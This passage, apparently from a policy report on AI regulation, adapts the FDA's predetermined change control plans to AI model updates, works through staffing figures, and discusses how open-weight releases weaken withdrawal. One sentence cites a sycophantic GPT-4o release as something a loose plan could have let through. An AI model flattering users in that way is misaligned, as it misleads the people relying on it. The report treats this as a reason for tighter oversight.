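American medical device law offers a way to handle some of these changes. Since December 2022, it has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

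For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for new brands of scanner. The maker would agree beforehand on the test images and the minimum share of tumours the software must find. If a retrained version fell below that minimum, the maker couldn't release it under the plan.

The chat service's developer could agree on a similar plan for adding a language. The plan might require 100,000 simulated conversations, native speakers to check some of the grades, and a week of service to only 1% of the expected users. It could also set a failure rate at which the developer has to switch the language off. ICAT's manual gives car manufacturers a more limited option. They can document a regular series of similar updates, such as new map data, once as a class, provided the updated system isn't type-approved.

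Plans like these would save only a modest amount of work. Suppose five developers each release four new models and make 20 smaller changes a year. A full reassessment of a new model takes 400 working days of staff time, and a partial retest after a smaller change takes 30. At 220 working days per person a year, the authority needs 50 staff. If advance plans cover 70 of the 100 smaller changes, and checking each of these takes two days, the authority still needs about 41 staff, because the 20 full reassessments alone require about 36.

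The main benefit would be speed, because developers could make 70 changes a year without waiting for a decision. To reduce the workload much further, the authority would have to reuse evidence from one model to the next. It can reuse the audit if the organisation hasn't changed, and perhaps the test results for account checks and monitoring. It can't safely reuse the results of capability tests, since a new model may succeed at tasks its predecessor always failed.

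The plan also has to state what it doesn't cover. If it allowed any fine-tuning that passed the usual tests, OpenAI could have released the sycophantic GPT-4o under it. A safer plan would name the training data and the behaviour the developer intends to change, and require a partial retest if any other behaviour changed noticeably. Weights from a new training run, or tools that act on outside systems, should always go back to the authority.

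### When the developer has published the weights

Withdrawing an approval is most effective when someone can remove the product from use. *Certified Safe* describes how the US Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists in 1937 to recover a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died, but the inspectors retrieved the remaining 234 gallons.

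Once a model's weights are published, restricting or withdrawing its approval has little effect, because anyone may have kept a copy. People can also fine-tune their copies and apply any new method that makes the model more capable, so the triggers in the decision table continue to occur.

The authority has to allow for this before publication. It could make the hosted trial last six months, so that specialists with full access to the weights have time to fine-tune the model and look for better ways of using it. In the earlier example, one new method raised the success rate on hacking tasks from 8% to 31%. If the authority finds an improvement that large during the trial, it should expect more, and refuse publication unless the model would still be acceptable after another improvement of that size. Someone might still find a better method after the trial ends.
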